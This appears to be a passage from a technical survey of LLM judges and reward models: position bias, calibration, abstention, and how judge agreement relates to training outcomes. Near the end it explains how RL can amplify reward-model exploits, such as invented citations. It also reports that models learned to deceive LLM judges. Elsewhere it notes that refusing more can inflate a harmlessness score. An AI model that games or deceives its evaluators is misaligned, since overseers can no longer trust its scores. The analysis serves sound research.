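Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had Llama-3.1-8B compare responses in both orders, with ties allowed. Accuracy on *RewardBench* rose from 56.7% to 73.1% when they combined the probabilities from the two orders before taking a verdict, instead of taking a verdict from each order and combining those. On pairs from the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues where the human labellers were unanimous, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 78.1%.

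Most judges gain less from correcting for the order of the answer options. When Agnihotri and Kapoor tested a 27-billion-parameter Qwen judge, omitting this correction lowered its score by 5.4 points on the program-checked answers of Frick and colleagues and by 8.8 on RM-Bench. In *LCES* (2025), which scores essays by comparing them with one another, the correction raised agreement with human graders by at most 0.026 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The smaller models, whose verdicts contradicted each other more often, gained the most.

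Position bias probably explains little of the gap on LitBench or the website votes, because the judges there already saw each pair in both orders.

Running both orders doubles the number of judgments, but Cai and colleagues show that this isn't always necessary for ranking chatbots. Suppose the judge compares chatbot A with B, B with C, and C with A, each time with the first-named chatbot first. If each chatbot has a fixed quality score, the quality differences cancel out around the loop, and the three log-odds add up to 3b, three times the position bias. This method works only if the bias is the same in every comparison, whereas running both orders still works when the bias varies between pairs.

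### Using the whole range of scores

A judge can also score each response separately, which avoids position bias but produces ties. Suppose a judge scores two responses from 1 to 9. It gives the first a 55% chance of a 7 and a 45% chance of an 8, and the second a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The usual method takes the most likely score, which is 7 for both, and records a tie. Using the mean scores instead, 7.45 and 6.6, gives a clear preference for the first response.

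Wang and colleagues compared the two methods, with and without a short explanation before the score. The MT-Bench rows use the pairs on which people were unanimous.

| Judge and test (% accuracy) | Most likely score | Mean score | Most likely, with reasoning | Mean, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, *RewardBench* | 84.0 | 88.0 | 85.1 | 87.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, *RewardBench* | 72.2 | 79.3 | 69.6 | 72.7 |
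| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 80.5 | 83.2 | 81.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 71.9 | 81.5 | 74.9 | 78.7 |

Breaking ties accounts for almost all of the improvement on *RewardBench*. When Llama judged without reasoning, its most likely scores were tied on 35% of the pairs, and the mean score was higher for the right response in 69% of those. If each tie counts as half right, the formula for contradictory verdicts gives a gain of 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.5), or 6.7 points, close to the observed 7.1. For GPT-4o, the formula gives 3.7 points, and the observed gain was 4.0. Averaging repeated scores, as Lail and Markham did, breaks ties in much the same way.

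Reasoning reduces the benefit because it narrows the range of scores the judge might give a response. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores on *RewardBench* was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. But reasoning raised Llama's accuracy on *RewardBench* from 68.6% to 74.2% when the model compared two responses directly. The judges in this experiment date from 2024 and wrote only brief explanations, so the result may not apply to models trained to reason.

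Trained reward models can lose information in the same way. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports that using a trained model's most likely score instead of its mean lowered performance by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because of ties. Using the mean can therefore close the part of a gap that comes from a coarse scale, but it helps less when a judge already chooses between two responses.

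### How overconfident are judges?

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) compared judges' confidence with the majority choice of several people. AlpacaEval contains general instructions, and TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts. All figures are percentages.

| Judge and test | Agreement | Calibration error, token probability | Calibration error, written confidence | Calibration error, simulated annotators |
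|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, AlpacaEval | 72.4 | 21.7 | 21.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo, TL;DR | 76.0 | 19.6 | 19.4 | 3.9 |
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval | 61.8 | 37.4 | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| Mistral-7B, TL;DR | 66.1 | 30.6 | 33.5 | 10.3 |

GPT-4-turbo's average confidence on AlpacaEval was about 94%, but it agreed with people only 72% of the time. It may have been overconfident at every level of confidence. Asking it to write down its confidence did not help.

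For the last column, the researchers put five choices by one annotator into the prompt, repeated this with four other annotators, and averaged the resulting probabilities, so the judge was no longer zero-shot. Much of the improvement in calibration did not depend on what the annotators had chosen. With random labels on the examples, GPT-4-turbo's calibration error still fell to 11.3% on AlpacaEval and 7.9% on TL;DR. The annotators' real choices also raised agreement, by only 1 point for GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval but by 6.6 for Mistral.

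Training on preferences seems to reduce overconfidence. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had a calibration error of 26.7% on *RewardBench* before this training. Training on preference pairs lowered the error to 10.6%, and adding labels for good, normal and bad responses lowered it to 5.2%. The researchers measured calibration by sorting responses into those same three levels, which favours the model trained on the labels.

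Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated the probabilities of their untrained Qwen judge and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 on the same 100 labelled items, then compared the two. On the program-checked answers, the Brier scores were almost equal, at 0.222 for the judge and 0.217 for the reward model. On tests closer to its training format, the reward model did much better, scoring 0.079 against the judge's 0.219 on RM-Bench and 0.153 against 0.215 on RewardBench 2, so calibrating both models on the same data didn't remove its advantage there. The researchers used both models as baselines for their own company's judge, so they had little reason to favour either.

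Reward models also vary in calibration. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that the best-calibrated models on *RewardBench 2* tended to be accurate, but the relationship was imperfect.

### Fitting a correction to human labels

Temperature scaling divides all the log-odds by one positive number, T, which researchers choose to fit a set of labelled pairs. The corrected probability is σ(d/T). Because T is positive, d/T has the same sign as d, so

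σ(d/T) > 1/2 exactly when d > 0

In the example with 20 pairs, a T of 2.6 would turn the overconfident 90% into 70%. It would also turn the accurate 60% into 54%, because the same T applies to both groups. The judge would still get the same 13 pairs right.

Platt scaling uses two numbers, a and c, and gives σ(a × d + c). The constant c could change a verdict. If the judge saw only one order, c can correct its average position bias. Once a researcher has removed position bias, c should be zero, because it is arbitrary which response counts as X. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove more generally, for scores of single answers, that any correction which always turns a higher score into a higher probability keeps the answers in the same order.

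A negative value of *a* would reverse every verdict. This helps only if the judge does worse than chance, as the untrained judges did on Chinese promotional writing. A developer would need labels to find that out.

Fitting one or two calibration parameters takes few labels, but the labels must come from the task where the judge will be used. Afrin and Shihab tested 13 judges on eight kinds of task, using labels for correctness. Temperature scaling fitted to 16 labelled answers from the new task had a harm rate of 9%, compared with 34% for Platt scaling fitted on another task. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee good calibration on a new task without labels from that task. For Agnihotri and Kapoor's Qwen judge, a correction fitted on mathematics lowered calibration error on mathematics from 13.3% to 6.2%, but raised it on precise instructions from 19.9%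 to 30.0%.

To change verdicts in a useful way, a correction usually needs information beyond d. Suppose users like charts, and let x be the number of extra charts in response X. The corrected log-odds could be

a × d + c × x

If a = 1, c = 0.3 and X has two extra charts, a judge's preference of −0.5 becomes +0.1, and the verdict changes from Y to X. This kind of correction can reduce the part of the gap that comes from differences in taste. It is also a very small trained reward model that takes the judge's preference as one of its inputs. It can learn only about features that someone chose to include.

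Cai and colleagues worked out when it pays to build on judges' preferences at all. They estimate how people would rank N chatbots from n human comparisons and a much larger number of judges' verdicts. For large n, the expected errors, measured as extra prediction loss, are approximately

- human comparisons alone: (N − 1) / 2n
- judges' shared ranking, rescaled to fit the human comparisons: 1 / 2n + Δ

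where Δ is the error that remains because judges and people rank the chatbots differently. With 20 chatbots, the judges' ranking is better if Δ is below 9/n. That limit is 0.09 with 100 human comparisons but only about 0.003 with 3,200. Judges are therefore most useful when labels are scarce, and their shared errors matter more as labels accumulate.

The adaptive method uses the human comparisons to adjust the shared ranking as well as its scale. With 21 judges, it ranked chatbots well on Chatbot Arena even with fewer than 800 human comparisons, too few for the human-only method to work reliably. But ranking chatbots is easier than predicting individual votes, because errors on single pairs can average out.

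### What abstaining costs

A judge can reach higher agreement by giving verdicts only when its confidence is above a threshold. Jung and colleagues chose the threshold using 500 human labels. They started with the strictest threshold and lowered it while a statistical upper bound on disagreement stayed within the permitted level. The procedure should keep disagreement within that level in at least 90% of repeated trials. To save money, they passed a pair from a cheap judge to a stronger one only when the cheap judge's confidence was too low.

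On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it judged every pair. With a target of 85% agreement, the method gave verdicts on 63.2% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of trials. Trusting GPT-4 whenever its confidence was at least 85% gave verdicts on 95.2% of the pairs but met the target in only 0.1% of trials. On TL;DR, with a 90% target, the method gave verdicts on 55.7% of the pairs.

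Abstaining doesn't improve the verdicts on the pairs the system skips. If GPT-4 agreed with people as often as the combined system did on the pairs the system kept, GPT-4 agreed with them only about 66% of the time on the skipped pairs. Some of that shortfall is unavoidable because people disagreed more with each other on those pairs. In a separate check with a 90% target, an average of 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority on skipped pairs, compared with 90.2% on kept pairs.

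Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, tested abstention on four datasets with an 85% target, using newer judges that included GPT-OSS-120B. HH-RLHF contains Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The second column gives the chance that one of the judges, Qwen2.5-72B, is more confident on a pair where it agrees with people than on one where it disagrees. At 50%, its confidence would be useless for deciding when to abstain.

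| Dataset | Confidence ranks correctly (%) | Pairs kept, token probability (%) | Target met (%) | Pairs kept, learned confidence (%) | Target met (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 75 | 56.2 | 87.1 | 56.4 | 92.7 |
| TL;DR | 63 | 43.8 | 74.9 | 47.6 | 79.2 |
| AlpacaEval | 60 | 37.6 | 86.9 | 38.4 | 94.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 55 | 58.6 | 0.0 | 36.9 | 51.6 |

The researchers learned the confidence score by training a small network on about 3,000 extra examples per dataset to predict when the judge would agree with people. This helped most on HH-RLHF, where token probabilities never met the target, but the system still skipped almost two thirds of the pairs there and missed the target about half the time. Jin and colleagues point out that the method relies on agreement rising with confidence, which doesn't always happen.

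A trained reward model can also abstain, by skipping pairs with close scores. Comparing a judge's agreement on its most confident verdicts with a reward model's agreement on every pair would therefore make the gap look too small. A fair test would have both models skip the same share of pairs and would include the cost of having people label the rest.

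## Does lower agreement make the trained model worse?

Lower agreement sometimes makes the trained model worse, but the size of the agreement gap is a poor guide to how much worse. In an early comparison, people liked models trained on a zero-shot judge's labels about as much as models trained on human labels, although the judge's labels had produced less accurate reward models. In later experiments, the trained models did turn out worse, most clearly with a judge whose errors mostly favoured one style.

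### Human and AI labels compared after training

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model writes the preference labels and the rest of the process is the same as in RLHF. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) had PaLM 2 Large, a Google model from 2023, relabel pairs of responses that people had already labelled. They trained one reward model on each set of labels, then used each reward model to train the smallest version of PaLM 2. For summaries and helpful dialogue, people compared the trained models' responses with the starting model's. For harmless dialogue, they rated each response as harmless or harmful.

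| % | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's agreement with people | 78.0 | 69.1 | 72.1 |
| Accuracy of reward model, human labels | 79.3 | 76.0 | 72.1 |
| Accuracy of reward model, judge's labels | 74.2 | 67.8 | 69.7 |
| Final model, human labels | 73 preferred | 64 preferred | 76 harmless |
| Final model, judge's labels | 71 preferred | 63 preferred | 88 harmless |

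The judge's agreement figure for summaries is probably too high, because it covers only pairs on which the annotators were highly confident. The judge was not strictly zero-shot on harmlessness, because its prompt for that task included two worked examples.

Reward models trained on the judge's labels were 2 to 8 points less accurate than those trained on human labels, but the final models showed no matching drop in quality. When people compared the final models directly, they chose the one trained on the judge's labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. It also scored 12 points higher on harmlessness, although a model can raise that score simply by refusing more requests.

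Lower agreement made the trained models only slightly worse. One reason may be that the reward models trained on human labels had higher agreement partly because they learned their own annotators' habits, which the people who rated the final models may not have shared.

Using a much weaker judge made the trained model only slightly worse. The smallest PaLM 2 agreed with people only 62.7% of the time when labeling summaries, yet people preferred the model trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the model trained on the large judge's labels. After an adjustment for length, both figures were 59%.

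Another test suggests that lower agreement does make the trained model worse. Lee and colleagues labelled the summaries with two different prompts, which gave 76.1% and 78.0% agreement, and trained a model on each set of labels. In direct comparisons, people preferred the model trained on the higher-agreement labels 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length.

Agreement alone does not easily explain both results. Cutting agreement by 15 points lowered the win rate over the starting model by 3 points, while cutting it by 2 points lowered the win rate by 4, from 67% to 63%. Some of this is noise, since the same labelling method beat the starting model 67% of the time in this test and 71% in the main comparison.

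A developer who chose between these two reward models by accuracy would have ended up with the worse final model. The reward model trained on the less accurate labels agreed with 77.9% of held-out human choices, while the one trained on the more accurate labels agreed with 74.2%.

### When the judge rewards style over correctness

An average can hide large differences between kinds of request. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rank nine responses to each of 18,500 prompts in Chinese and English, then had people check samples of 500 pairs from the main categories. In a second version, they gave the judge the standard answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions and had it check correctness first.

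| Type of request | Labels correct (%) | Labels correct with standard answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 48 | 82 |
| Mathematics | 56 | 80 |
| Open questions | 78 | 78 |
| Other | 57 | 57 |
| All | 59 | 68 |

The researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter model on each set of labels. For each of 240 new prompts, evaluators who did not know which model had written which response chose between each trained model's response and the starting model's. They also marked each response as satisfactory only if it was honest, harmless and helpful.

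| Model | Satisfactory responses (of 240) | Preferred to the starting model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 151 | 50.0 |
| Ordinary labels, early in training | 150 | 51.5 |
| Ordinary labels, middle | 140 | 58.1 |
| Ordinary labels, late | 131 | 54.4 |
| Labels checked for correctness, middle | 156 | 56.9 |

When the model was trained with ordinary labels, people came to prefer its responses but found fewer of them satisfactory. Li and colleagues found that it mostly won by adding detail to responses that were already good. Asked for the cost of a $25 haircut with a 15% tip, both models correctly answered $28.75, but the trained model also showed its working and won. On other requests, the added detail introduced new mistakes.

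A difference of 11 responses out of 240 could be chance, but the model's average on four standard tests also fell from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 steps of training. With the checked labels, the average stayed at 47.3. The run with checked labels also used about 1,000 extra training pairs aimed at safety, but a run without them did just as well on the standard tests.

Training on checked labels did not improve the model's results on the mathematics prompts. It gave satisfactory answers to 5 of the 20 before training, and to 5 after training on either ordinary or checked labels. On multiple-choice questions, it gave 12 satisfactory answers before training, 11 after training on ordinary labels, and 15 after training on checked ones.

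Testing the reward models on held-out AI labels would not have revealed the problem. The model trained on ordinary labels matched 85.0% of them, and the model trained on checked labels matched 85.7%. Both had learned their labels well, but many of the ordinary labels were wrong.

### Nine reward models and one language model

Frick and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether agreement with people predicts the outcome of training. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, most of them from Chatbot Arena. Nine trained reward models scored all the responses. For each reward model, the researchers paired its top-scoring response with a random lower-ranked one and trained a copy of Llama on those pairs with DPO.

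They put the nine resulting models and three unaltered Llama models on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024. The last column below converts each model's score into the share of votes it should win against the untrained Llama. The conversion uses the site's usual scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

| Reward model that supplied the labels | Arena score | 95% interval | Expected votes against untrained Llama (%) |
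|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 55 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 54 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 54 |
| OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 53 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 52 |
| None (untrained Llama) | 1178 | 1168–1187 | 50 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 50 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 49 |
| InternLM2-20B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 49 |
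| Nemotron-4-340B | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 49 |

Four of the nine reward models did not improve Llama, though the differences are too small to show that they made it worse. Even the best labels changed the vote by only about 5 points.

Of the measures the researchers tried, agreement with individual human votes predicted these scores best. *RewardBench* scores correlated negatively with them, and how well a reward model ranked 20 chatbots barely predicted them. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the chatbots better than the other eight reward models did but agreed with the fewest individual votes, and training on its labels gave no improvement.

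Agreement with votes may be only a loose predictor of the trained model's final score. Across the nine reward models, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.7, but with so few models the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Leaving out the two Athene models, which some of the same researchers had helped build, lowers the correlation to about 0.3. OffsetBias agreed with only 59% of votes but clearly improved Llama, while the larger InternLM2 agreed with 61% and did not.

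A reward model's weakest area may matter more than its average. When Frick and colleagues gave more weight to each reward model's worst categories of request, the correlation rose to as much as 0.80. They suggest that a language model can exploit any weak area during training.

The experiment used one base model and one training method, and none of the nine labellers was a zero-shot judge. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched Athene's agreement with votes, so training Llama on their labels might have worked about as well as training it on Athene's, but nobody tested this.

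### A higher benchmark score but worse labels

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) needed a labeller for a large set of preference pairs. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 83.9% on *RewardBench 2*, and the untrained judge Qwen3-235B scored 74.4%. But in early experiments, labelling with the reward model's scores significantly degraded the models trained on those labels, so the researchers chose the judge.

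This is a direct counterexample to picking the labeller with the highest agreement, but the researchers give no figures for the damage and don't explain it. *RewardBench 2* also doesn't measure taste, so the reward model's lead there doesn't show that it agreed better with people about the responses it had to label.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, also found that judges' agreement scores on a fixed test did not accurately reflect how useful the judges were in training. Their controlled experiment used one large language model as the standard of correct judgement, trained smaller judges to match it, and then used those judges to train other language models. Because the standard was a language model, the experiment isolates the effect of the judge but does not measure what people would have preferred.

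### Random and systematic errors

Average agreement treats all errors alike, but training does not. Suppose people prefer the first of two responses with probability q, and a labeller flips their choice at random with probability e. The probability that the label favours the first response is then

q′ = 1/2 + (1 − 2e) × (q − 1/2)

As long as e is below 1/2, q′ is on the same side of 1/2 as q, so a reward model with enough data still learns which response people prefer. If e is 0.3, the preference in the labels is only 40% as strong, and the reward model needs about six times as many labels (1 / 0.4²) to learn it equally well. Developers can often afford this because AI labels are cheap.

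More labels do not correct a systematic error. Two judges can each agree with people on 80% of pairs but make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose the first judge's mistakes are random, while the second is wrong whenever a plain, correct response is paired with a detailed, incorrect one, and right otherwise. A reward model trained on the second judge's labels learns to give detailed, incorrect responses high scores, and the language model learns to write them. This is close to what happened with GPT-3.5's ordinary labels, and a judge's bias toward length can have the same effect.

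The difference may also explain why labels from the smallest PaLM 2 did so little harm. On 56% of pairs, that model picked the same position again after the two responses were swapped. Errors caused by position depend little on what the responses contain, so a reward model that scores one response at a time can't easily learn them. The reward model trained on these labels agreed with people 66.4% of the time, slightly more often than the judge had, although the test pairs were different.

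### Which pairs the labeller gets wrong

A wrong label does less harm when people are almost evenly divided, because either response would be a reasonable example to learn from. Language models also seem to learn less from pairs of similar quality. Melikidze and colleagues collected responses from 30 models to the UltraFeedback prompts and compared ways of choosing which two to pair. The table shows the judge's average scores for the winning and losing responses, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the gains over the starting model in percentage points.

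| How the pairs were chosen | Winner's score | Loser's score | Gain of language model, four tests | Gain of reward model, *RewardBench 2* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two strong responses (MaxMinLCB) | 4.86 | 4.68 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| At random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| One strong, one weak (DRTS) | 4.75 | 1.97 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-32B against Qwen3-0.6B | 4.55 | 2.92 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Much of the language models' gain comes from AlpacaEval 2, where another language model judges the responses. But the pattern holds on the other three tests, with average gains of 1.3, 3.6, 8.3 and 7.7 points.

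The choice of pairs can therefore matter more than a modest difference in agreement. A judge and a reward model will probably give the same label when one response is much better than the other, and those pairs taught the language model most. The last row used no labeller, because the researchers assumed that the larger Qwen model had written the better response. These labels were enough to train a language model with DPO, but they produced by far the worst reward model in the table.

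### How far apart the scores are

Agreement also ignores how far apart a reward model scores two responses, which matters when the scores drive reinforcement learning. Suppose a language model chooses between two responses with scores r₁ and r₂, and picks the first with probability p = σ(θ). Its average reward is p × r₁ + (1 − p) × r₂, and the slope that training follows is

slope = p × (1 − p) × (r₁ − r₂)

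When p is 0.5, scores of 2 and 0 give a slope of 0.5, while scores of 0.02 and 0 give a slope of 0.005. Both pairs of scores rank the responses correctly, so both count as 100% agreement, but the language model learns a hundred times more slowly from the second pair.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers took the reward they treated as the truth and moved its scores closer together without changing their order. The resulting reward model was still perfectly accurate, but it trained a small language model less well than some less accurate reward models did. Some training methods avoid this problem by rescaling the rewards within each group of responses, which undoes a uniform compression. But rescaling can't separate responses with identical scores, and zero-shot judges often give identical scores when they score responses one at a time.

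### Responses that the agreement test never included

Training changes the responses that the reward model scores. Suppose one in a thousand responses from the starting model contains a trick that the reward model overrates, such as a confident reference to a source that doesn't exist. In a test of 1,000 pairs, the trick would appear in about two pairs, so it could lower agreement by at most about 0.2 percentage points.

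Reinforcement learning can make the trick common. Developers usually maximise the reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model π₀. The ideal solution to that problem is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

If β is 0.1 and the trick earns one extra point of reward, its odds rise by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. A trick that appeared once in a thousand responses would then appear in about 96% of them. Real training may never produce the trick, or may stop before it becomes this common, but high agreement on the starting model's responses doesn't protect against it.

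DPO, as Frick and colleagues used it, carries less of this risk because each reward model scored only responses that Llama generated before DPO training. They acknowledge that methods that keep generating and scoring new responses may need different qualities in a reward model, which is one reason their correlation may not hold for ordinary RLHF.

A reward model trained on the starting model's responses can also become out of date as the language model changes. Lee and colleagues tried to avoid this by having the smallest PaLM 2 score each new response from 1 to 10 during training, instead of training a reward model on its labels. People preferred the resulting model's summaries to those of a model trained with a reward model based on the same judge's labels 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length.

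A language model can still exploit a judge's weaknesses when the judge scores its responses directly. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, some models earned high scores by learning to write responses that deceived language-model judges, including judges that weren't used to train them.
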